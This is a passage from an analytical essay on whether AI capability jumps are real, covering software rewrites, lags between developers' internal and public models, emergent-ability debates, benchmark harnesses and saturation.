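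Netscape also kept postponing the release. According to Linux Today, the new engine for displaying web pages had worked well for nearly a year, but the team had decided to build a whole platform around it, with its own interface, mail program and much else. In effect, this raised the margin $m$ during the project, and every addition lengthened the wait. Jamie Zawinski, a longtime Netscape engineer who resigned in 1999, said the company should have shipped version 5.0 within six months of publishing its source code (Festa, 1999). Because that code was public, outsiders could follow the rewrite in detail, but customers still had nothing new to use.

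When version 6.0 finally came out, it was in some ways a step backwards. Users complained of bugs, instability and missing conveniences, such as a menu when they right-clicked in a text box. Joel on Software's *Netscape Goes Bonkers* (2000) quotes Lou Montulli, one of the browser's original programmers, on what the rewrite threw away. He wrote that the 5,000 lines of old code for downloading files may have been ugly, "but at least they worked". That code had needed three years of tuning before it could handle 60 types of server.

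AOL, which had bought Netscape, dismantled it in July 2003 (Willison, 2003, *Netscape R.I.P*). The rewrite was probably not the only cause. Microsoft was giving its browser away with Windows, and Netscape might have lost much of its market even with a new release every year. But Montulli agreed with Spolsky's verdict and said the rewrite was one of the major reasons he resigned. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation kept the new code and later used it in the Firefox browser.

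### Is a rewrite only a matter of visibility?

Engineers undertake a rewrite because they expect the new design to go further than the old one could, or to improve faster. If they are right, something real has changed, even though the rewrite model makes the leap look like an illusion caused by hidden work. The change would still be there if customers had seen every intermediate build.

Musk's "local maximum" claim is that the old approach could improve only up to a ceiling. Suppose the old product in the example could never have got beyond 55. Then 15 of the 20 points in the leap were out of its reach, no matter how often the company released updates. Other changes affect how fast the product improves. Better labelling tools let engineers train the next network sooner and on cleaner data, though they don't improve a car directly. Tesla likewise claimed that the new compiler in 14.3 sped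 up work on future models, a benefit that customers could notice only in later versions.

The share of a leap that is ordinary progress built up out of sight depends on how much the same engineers could have improved the old design in that time. If they could have added 2 points a month, the old product would also have reached 70 by month ten. If 2 points a month was also the old product's established trend, then by AI Impacts' method, there is no discontinuity, because the leap equals ten months of progress at the earlier rate and took ten months. If the trend was only half a point a month, the leap equals 40 months of progress, so the discontinuity is 40 minus 10, or 30 months.

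As with a shorter release lag, customers can learn only from later releases whether the pace has really changed. Tesla's 2018 overhaul seems to have brought at most a single leap, if Musk's dates are roughly right, because progress was slowing again at about that time. His claim about the 2020 rewrite is harder to check because no single public measure of driving ability covers the years before and after it.

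Failed rewrites are easy to overlook. If the new system never catches up with the old one, the company may quietly abandon it, and customers see only a product that stopped improving for a while. Lists of famous rewrites therefore overrepresent those that ended in a sudden improvement. Netscape's failed rewrite is well known partly because the company had published the code.

### Training a new language model

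A company training a new generation of language model also builds the replacement while customers use the old one. The new network starts with random weights, so it is useless at first. It overtakes the old model at some point during development, and customers get it on a single day. Tesla's version 12.5, a network with five times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as version 12.4, resembles this case more closely than the 2020 rewrite did.

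The analogy is weaker in other respects. Netscape's programmers had to replace years of accumulated fixes, whereas an AI company can reuse most of its data, training code and tests. The new model starts from zero, but catching up mainly takes computing time. Developers can also predict a good deal about a large training run from smaller ones, so they have a much better idea than Netscape did of when the replacement will catch up.

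A company can also keep improving the old product in the meantime, as OpenAI did with its releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the example, if the old product rises from 50 to 60 during the ten months, customers see a jump of only 10 when the new one arrives at 70.

Reasoning models brought large improvements without a rewrite. Developers made them by adding a new kind of training to models that already worked. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, for example, so it didn't need the months of silence that a rewrite would have taken to get back to V3's level.

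A new model can also fall short of the old ones, as GPT-4.5 did. This does less damage than a bad browser or a bad driving update, because a company can offer several models at once and let customers keep the one they prefer, while a car runs only one version at a time.

The rewrite model's point about the first six months applies best to AI development. A company that is training a new model does not yet have a better one, and for part of the run its best model may be the one the public is using. News that a training run has started is therefore weak evidence that the company has a better model than the one it has released.

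## How far ahead of the public are developers' internal models?

A developer has an internal lead once its new model overtakes the one customers use. In the known cases, this lead seems to have lasted from a few weeks to several months. More exact estimates are difficult because developers rarely publish freeze dates, so people count from whatever other date they know.

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, says that the model was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. According to Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research,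 risk assessment and iteration. "Iteration" suggests that OpenAI was still changing the model during those months. If so, it finished the released version less than six months before the public got it.

None of the clocks in this table starts at a freeze date.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
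| o1 | First reports of Q*, November 2023 | First o1 models released, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", early 2024 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2–5 or 6–9 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | First report, summer 2025 | Still unreleased in August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
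| Claude Fable 5 (same class as Mythos Preview) | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First disclosed test results, 7 August 2026 | Release, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

The longest time in the table, ten months for o1, probably includes a lot of unfinished research. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and they treat Q*, an OpenAI project that news reports described in November 2023, as an early form of it. Outsiders did miss at least ten months of progress on reasoning models, but OpenAI may have spent that time developing a promising research result rather than holding back a finished model. The full version of o1 didn't come out until December 2024.

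The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a single remark in January 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the model's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, one in June 2024 and one in October, and he didn't specify which he meant. The lag between training and release was 2 to 5 months if he meant the June version, or 6 to 9 months if he meant the October one. He also didn't say whether "training" meant only pretraining or included later refinement.

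When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which it would not release for months, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They see this as part of a growing tendency to reserve the most capable systems for internal use. However, a model that is better than GPT-5 at olympiad problems may not be better at other tasks, so this case is weak evidence of how far ahead internal models are overall.

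### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic published unusually good dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on how it tested a model, explains that early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. Staff got "the first early version" on 24 February 2026. Anthropic presumably kept improving the model after that, so even here the freeze date is missing.

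Some outsiders had access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, after a leak revealed the model's existence, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic was already testing it with selected customers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The general public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

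In a 12 June notice on *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was suspending access to both models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* refers to US export controls on Fable, and counts four months since 24 February without a public release of Mythos. The lag for this model class is therefore six weeks if measured to the announcement, fifteen weeks if measured to the first general release, or more than four months if the class is treated as still unreleased.

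The 27-day figure for Astra counts from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described results from internal tests "over the past few days". A working version must have existed by then, so OpenAI had Astra at least 27 days before customers did. But OpenAI was still developing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would slow this work until it had the right safeguards. If OpenAI changed the model after 7 August, it finished the version customers received less than 27 days before release, even though it had had a working version for longer.

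The time from first internal use to first general release can be roughly compared only for GPT-4 (about six months) and the Mythos class (about three and a half months). Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they count against the idea that developers now routinely hold models back for longer than they did in 2023. Internal use before release has become common. Pistillo finds signs of it for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier models are normally used internally for weeks or months before release.

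### Estimates of the lead

To estimate a developer's internal lead from its release lag, we also need to know what customers could already use, including models from other companies. At Epoch's rate of 14 ECI points a year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about seven and a half months ahead of Google's public models just before its release, but only about two months ahead of the best public models from any company.

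Buck Shlegeris, the Redwood post's main author, tried to estimate the value of what insiders know. He imagined choosing between working at a frontier AI company, with the usual access to private information, and owning a crystal ball that shows what he would know a certain number of months later. He guesses he would be indifferent if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he didn't conduct a proper survey.

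This estimates how useful the information is to Shlegeris himself, an AI safety researcher who talks to company staff all the time. Someone without his contacts would gain more from a job inside. His figure also covers much besides capabilities. He thinks the most important things insiders know are how companies train models to behave safely, what goes wrong and how the companies make decisions. He thinks staff no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them.

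Insiders can be surprised too. They know about their own company's models, but like outsiders, they usually have to wait for news of a rival's. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who built it, and that DeepSeek's V3 was better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and knowing them would have helped an outsider predict progress, even without access to any unreleased model.

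Information about a model can also become public long before the model does. From 7 April, anyone could read Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview, although almost nobody could use the model. The gap between internal models and publicly documented ones was therefore smaller that month than the gap between internal models and publicly available ones.

METR could compare internal and public models directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it evaluated public models as well as the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, so it overlapped with the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview. METR's summary doesn't give the size of the gap between internal and public models, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.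 It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Models that never ship

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company said it had no plans to offer the model to customers. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release.

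The report covers events up to 15 July, so we can use it to estimate Anthropic's lead on that date. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, apparently of Mythos 5, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz takes this to be about a month of progress. It would be slightly more at Epoch's rate, if a point means the same on both scales. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, so on this measure Anthropic was only about a month ahead of the best model it had offered to the public.

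The report shows a larger difference on another measure, a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which seems a considerable improvement for a month. However, newer models don't always score higher on this test, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have trained it in general skills it didn't need. He also presumes that the model is several releases ahead for internal purposes, since Anthropic compares it with the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This second inference is weak, because Anthropic said the new jump was smaller than that one, and a smaller jump could be almost any size. Anthropic did describe a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios reports that it also admitted to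 being less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models. Even a developer with full access may therefore not know exactly how far ahead its model is.

Unreleased models bias any table of release lags. The table leaves out models that are still waiting and models that will never ship, so it may miss the longest delays. The typical released model may have taken three months to reach customers while the developer never released a better one.

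The public can still benefit from a model that is never released. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. If that work improves a later model that Anthropic releases, customers receive some of the progress through that model. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 called the model behind both products its "latest and most capable". If Anthropic was counting Model 2, customers had access to a more capable model within seven weeks of 15 July, but if the phrase referred only to products, Model 2 may still have been ahead.

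A developer can also release a new model that isn't its best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. An outsider who applied the jump formula to Opus 4.8 would have underestimated Anthropic's internal progress and seen Fable 5, released twelve days later, as an abrupt acceleration.

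### What makes the lag shorter or longer

Competition is the main reason to release early. Buck and Anders think that OpenAI probably can't risk keeping a leading model to itself for seven months any more, because its rivals have caught up so much since ChatGPT. A model also earns little while customers can't use it. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive", since AI companies have to raise billions every year and investors want to see growing revenue.

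Developers can also save time by testing a model before they finish it. Pistillo notes that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 late in training, and that more staff used it over time. Developers can address problems found in this period before the model is frozen. In some cases, a developer can release a model with safeguards instead of withholding it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. Customers can then use the stronger model for most work, while Anthropic keeps that model's riskiest abilities out of general use.

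In 2026, the risk of misuse lengthened the lag for several models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra had reached a similar level and required stronger safeguards during development and before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model, these included stricter isolation and encryption of its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Governments can also add delays, as with the controls on Fable. AI Futures Notes mentions another case, in which the US government restricted GPT-5.6 from public deployment.

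A delay increases the internal lead only if the company keeps improving its models in the meantime. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused for two weeks one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the risks of developing and testing such models internally as well as of releasing them. If a company stops all improvement for two weeks, customers get the next model two weeks later but the company's lead doesn't grow, whereas if it delays only the release, its researchers keep improving the internal version and the lead grows by two weeks.

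AI Futures Notes argues that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use, because a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less time to understand what AI can do and concentrates power in the companies that have it. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The post also gives reasons to delay release. Criminals could use a public model, and rivals could use it for their own research or train cheaper models on its output (distillation). The post accepts that delaying the first models that could contribute to a catastrophe probably reduces the risk in the short term. But if the company releases after a long delay, the public faces the whole accumulated improvement at once.

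Developers also have to divide their computing power between customers and research, because a chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is even roughly right, a company short of chips would earn more in the long run by keeping its best research model for itself.

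### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from leading companies and universities. One question was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances, such as government intervention or a company's culture. Of all 25 participants, 17 expected internal use to become more common for a broader group of systems, those with advanced coding or research abilities.

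The most common reason participants gave for why companies might keep models internal was the advantage over competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing power came up in 10, and security, including the danger of distillation, in 6. The most common argument for public release was financial pressure, which also came up in 10 interviews. One participant expected companies to compromise by keeping their strongest model internal and selling cheaper ones distilled from it.

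These numbers don't represent the whole field's forecast. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also specifically sought people who had published on self-improving AI. They used Claude to sort the interviews into positions. The participants' reasons are probably more informative than the exact split. Events since the interviews fit both sides, as Anthropic has kept Model 2 for its own research but has also offered the public Fable 5.1, which it calls its most capable model.

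### Why the same lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the lag stays at three months. Whether customers are missing a little or a lot depends on how much a developer achieves in that time:

$$G = \bar{r}\,L$$

The capability gap $G$ is the lag $L$ multiplied by $\bar{r}$, the average rate of internal progress during the lag. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag produces a gap of 3.5 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same lag produces a gap of 7. Faster progress also widens the gap in time horizon. With a doubling time of 207 days, a model that is three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.35 times as long. If the doubling time is halved, it can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

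The capability gap between internal and public models can grow even as the delay before release shrinks. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, which amounts to 3 points at Epoch's rate of 6 points a year for models without long step-by-step reasoning. The 105 days from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 amount to 4 points at the newer rate of 14 points a year. Both figures are rough, since neither company necessarily progressed at the average rate.

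A company's lead over its competitors may also change the lag. Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten lags in the near term. But if one company's internal models speed up its research enough to put it securely ahead, it will have less reason to release them. The pace of progress and the lag would then increase together. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and the lag doubled from three to six months, the gap would grow fourfold, from 3.5 points to 14.

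Outsiders might not notice such an acceleration at first. Suppose a company freezes a version and then doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year. It releases that version two months after freezing it, but releases the next one eight months after freezing it. If the two releases are a year apart, the freeze dates are only six months apart, so customers see a gain of 14 points in a year, the same as before. On the day of the second release, the internal version is already almost 19 points ahead. If the company then releases a third version a year later, with a lag of two months again, that version would include 18 months of further work and score 42 points higher than the second.

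## Can the measure itself create a jump?

An outsider who could test every internal version on the day it was ready would still see some jumps, because a score can leap while the skill behind it climbs smoothly. This happens easily with long tasks that count only if the model finishes them. Suppose a task has $n$ steps in a row, all of which must succeed, and the model succeeds at each with probability $p$. If the steps are independent of one another, then

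$$P(\text{finish}) = p^{\,n}$$

For a task of 32 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

From the first row to the last, success per step rises by a tenth, the average number of steps triples, and the chance of finishing grows about twentyfold.

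The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test of this kind, a simulated company network with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The same attempts can be reported as the first completion by any model, which sounds like a new kind of ability, or as six more steps on average, which sounds like a good year's progress. By the formula, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and 22 steps to 97.6%, so halving the error rate would be enough to explain the difference.

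The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, but both finished fewer. With ten attempts each, the shortfall could be due to chance, but there are also good reasons to doubt that the steps are independent and equally hard.

A few steps may be much harder than the rest. If nearly every failed attempt ends at the same hard step, the finishing rate depends on the skill that step requires, and improvement on the other 31 hardly matters. Models can also retry after a mistake. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 3% chance of finishing all 32. A second, independent try at each step raises its success rate per step to 99% and its chance of finishing to 72%. Retries use tokens, so the token limit matters. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. In earlier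 tests of seven models, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of computing power brought a roughly similar gain in performance.

Making one error can also make a model more likely to make others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested without step-by-step reasoning made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. DeepSeek's V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn,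 while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100.

Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Someone who tests only single steps sees an improvement of half a percentage point and may conclude that progress is slowing to a stop, even though the length of task the model can complete has doubled. METR's time horizon can therefore keep doubling while the gains per step shrink.

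The jump in finished tasks is still real for someone who needs finished tasks. A customer may get little value from 22 steps out of 32, just as a driverless taxi that needs rescuing every day provides a poor service. But a jump in finished tasks doesn't mean that the model's underlying skill must have jumped as well.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. But Google's PaLM, with a similar design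 and about three times as many parameters, later succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests that scoring may be part of the explanation. If a test accepts only an exactly correct answer, a model gets no credit for getting more of the digits right in an arithmetic problem. On six tasks, the paper reports that small models got better at predicting the correct answer as their size increased, while their test scores stayed flat. But it calls this explanation incomplete, partly because the jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to pick a category.

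Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the scoring argument much more forcefully in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They use the formula above, treating the $L$ tokens of an answer as the steps and assuming that the success rate per token rises smoothly with the number of parameters. They admit in a footnote that the tokens aren't independent. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. The second can produce a jump even when the answer is a single choice. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49% scores zero, and at 51% it scores full marks.

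Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth climb. Even with the all-or-nothing score, a larger set of questions showed that the small models scored above zero. A test with 100 questions can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from complete inability. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image networks, where nobody had reported such jumps, by choosing a suitable metric.

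Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two collections of multiple-choice exams. It found that performance began to rise only after the training loss (the model's error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave the correct answer.

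*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's success depends partly on chance. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random starting points. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the longer sums and those that couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually as the models got larger. The two groups also appeared under a continuous score, so they weren't created by a pass mark.

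A developer can afford to train very few frontier models at full size, so a steady rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a jump. If that chance is 30% in one generation, 50% in the next and 70% in the one after, the developer might well see two models that can't do the task at all, followed by one that can.

In some cases the change inside the network is abrupt. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied copies of language models saved at different points in training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one copy and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use, went from weighting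 all the earlier words about equally to picking out the relevant ones. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability, so the patterns were probably a cause of the jump.

The same thing happened at different times in training depending on the starting point, and on average it happened earlier in larger models. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the tasks were very narrow. A frontier model learns many such skills at different times, so an average over many tests, such as the ECI, should still rise fairly smoothly.

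Conversely, a network can change gradually inside while its behaviour changes suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "grokking", in which a network slowly builds a general method for solving a problem while it still relies on memorised answers. This resembles a rewrite, except that even the developer may not notice the general method until it replaces the memorised answers.

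A jump under one metric is weak evidence of a jump in ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump remains when the metric or prompt changes, whether it appears in separate groups of questions as well as in the total, and whether a mechanism inside the network explains it. Outsiders can do all but the mechanism check if the developer lets them use the model, but for that one they usually need its weights.

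### The same model with two scores

A test result also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its task and determines what it can remember. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

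According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. With the same harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still enormous. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point leap appear only when the harness changes.

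OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness mattered. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed its history instead of cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it rightly points out that ChatGPT and Codex already used these settings, so customers had the benefit before the test results showed it. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use the same simple harness for everyone, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a company has improved its model or the software around it. It now publishes both scores.

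The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 can also exaggerate a steady improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the score for each level as the square of the model's efficiency compared with a human's, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% rather than 10%. If successive models needed eight, four, two and one times the human number of actions, they would score about 2%, 6%, 25% and 100%. But this probably isn't the main reason for Astra's leap. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, so most of the gain must have come from understanding more of the games.

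Evaluators also decide how long a model may work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, they used token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Larger budgets helped on many benchmarks, and newer models generally got further with them. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate progress more with each generation. If evaluators later raise the limit, improvements from several generations show up at once, much as they do after a long release interval. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

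Two results reported under the same model name may come from different systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is better at this test, but it also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

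### When a test is too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score close to the maximum. Suppose one model succeeds at 98% of short tasks and another at 99%. On a test of 100 such tasks, the expected difference is one task, which is too small to take seriously. But if a longer task consists of 32 such steps, each independent of the others, the first model would finish it 52% of the time and the second 72%. If a test of these longer tasks comes out a year later, the gap looks sudden, although both models are a year old.

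Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturated, and that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap in one skill, turning known software flaws into working exploits. Epoch's combined cyber index also put Mythos Preview well ahead.

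The ceiling can be lower than 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Only 60 to 70% of the tasks in one of the new benchmarks had a solution, by its creators' estimate, so Epoch counted 65% as full marks. Without that correction, a model that had solved every solvable task would seem to have about a third of the test left.

Scores on AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks are also close to the maximum. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

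A test that is too hard also hides differences in ability, because most models score near zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and a model half as good at such games would have scored about the same.

### More users and more money

People often judge AI by its effects in the world, such as how many people use it or how much work it does. These numbers can jump without any change in ability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers could already pay to use closely related models. ChatGPT gave everyone free access to such a model through a chat window. For most people this was their first conversation with a capable language model, so they saw several years of progress at once. Training for conversation did make the model easier to use, but access to it changed much more.

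The jump in recorded software vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026 is harder to interpret. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners. But Anthropic's programme for those partners, Project Glasswing, also included up to $100 million in usage credits. If a company spends far more on searching its code, it will probably find more flaws even with an older model.

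There is some evidence that older models could have found many of these flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had.

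On the other side, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it strengthen code it had already tested thoroughly.

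Epoch thinks the model is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This alone could produce a large jump in recorded vulnerabilities, because people have to check the reports. If a team can check 100 reports a week and one in ten is real, it confirms 10 vulnerabilities. If half are real, it confirms 50, even if the older model had flagged the same flaws in a much longer list.

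To find out how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the money, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget, and have equally busy people check the results. Existing benchmarks can't settle this because the best models had already saturated every one Epoch found for discovering flaws in source code.

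## Are some of the jumps real?

Some technologies really have improved suddenly, and would have done so even if everyone had been watching. Long gaps between releases, hidden rewrites and all-or-nothing tests can also make steady progress look sudden.

To find real jumps, AI Impacts collected examples of supposedly abrupt progress and checked them against earlier data. By 2020 it had studied nearly forty trends, from the spans of bridges to the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. It found ten events that each advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the telegraph cable of 1858, which let people send a message across the Atlantic without a ship. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this size. That share is surely too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after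 hearing that they might contain a jump.

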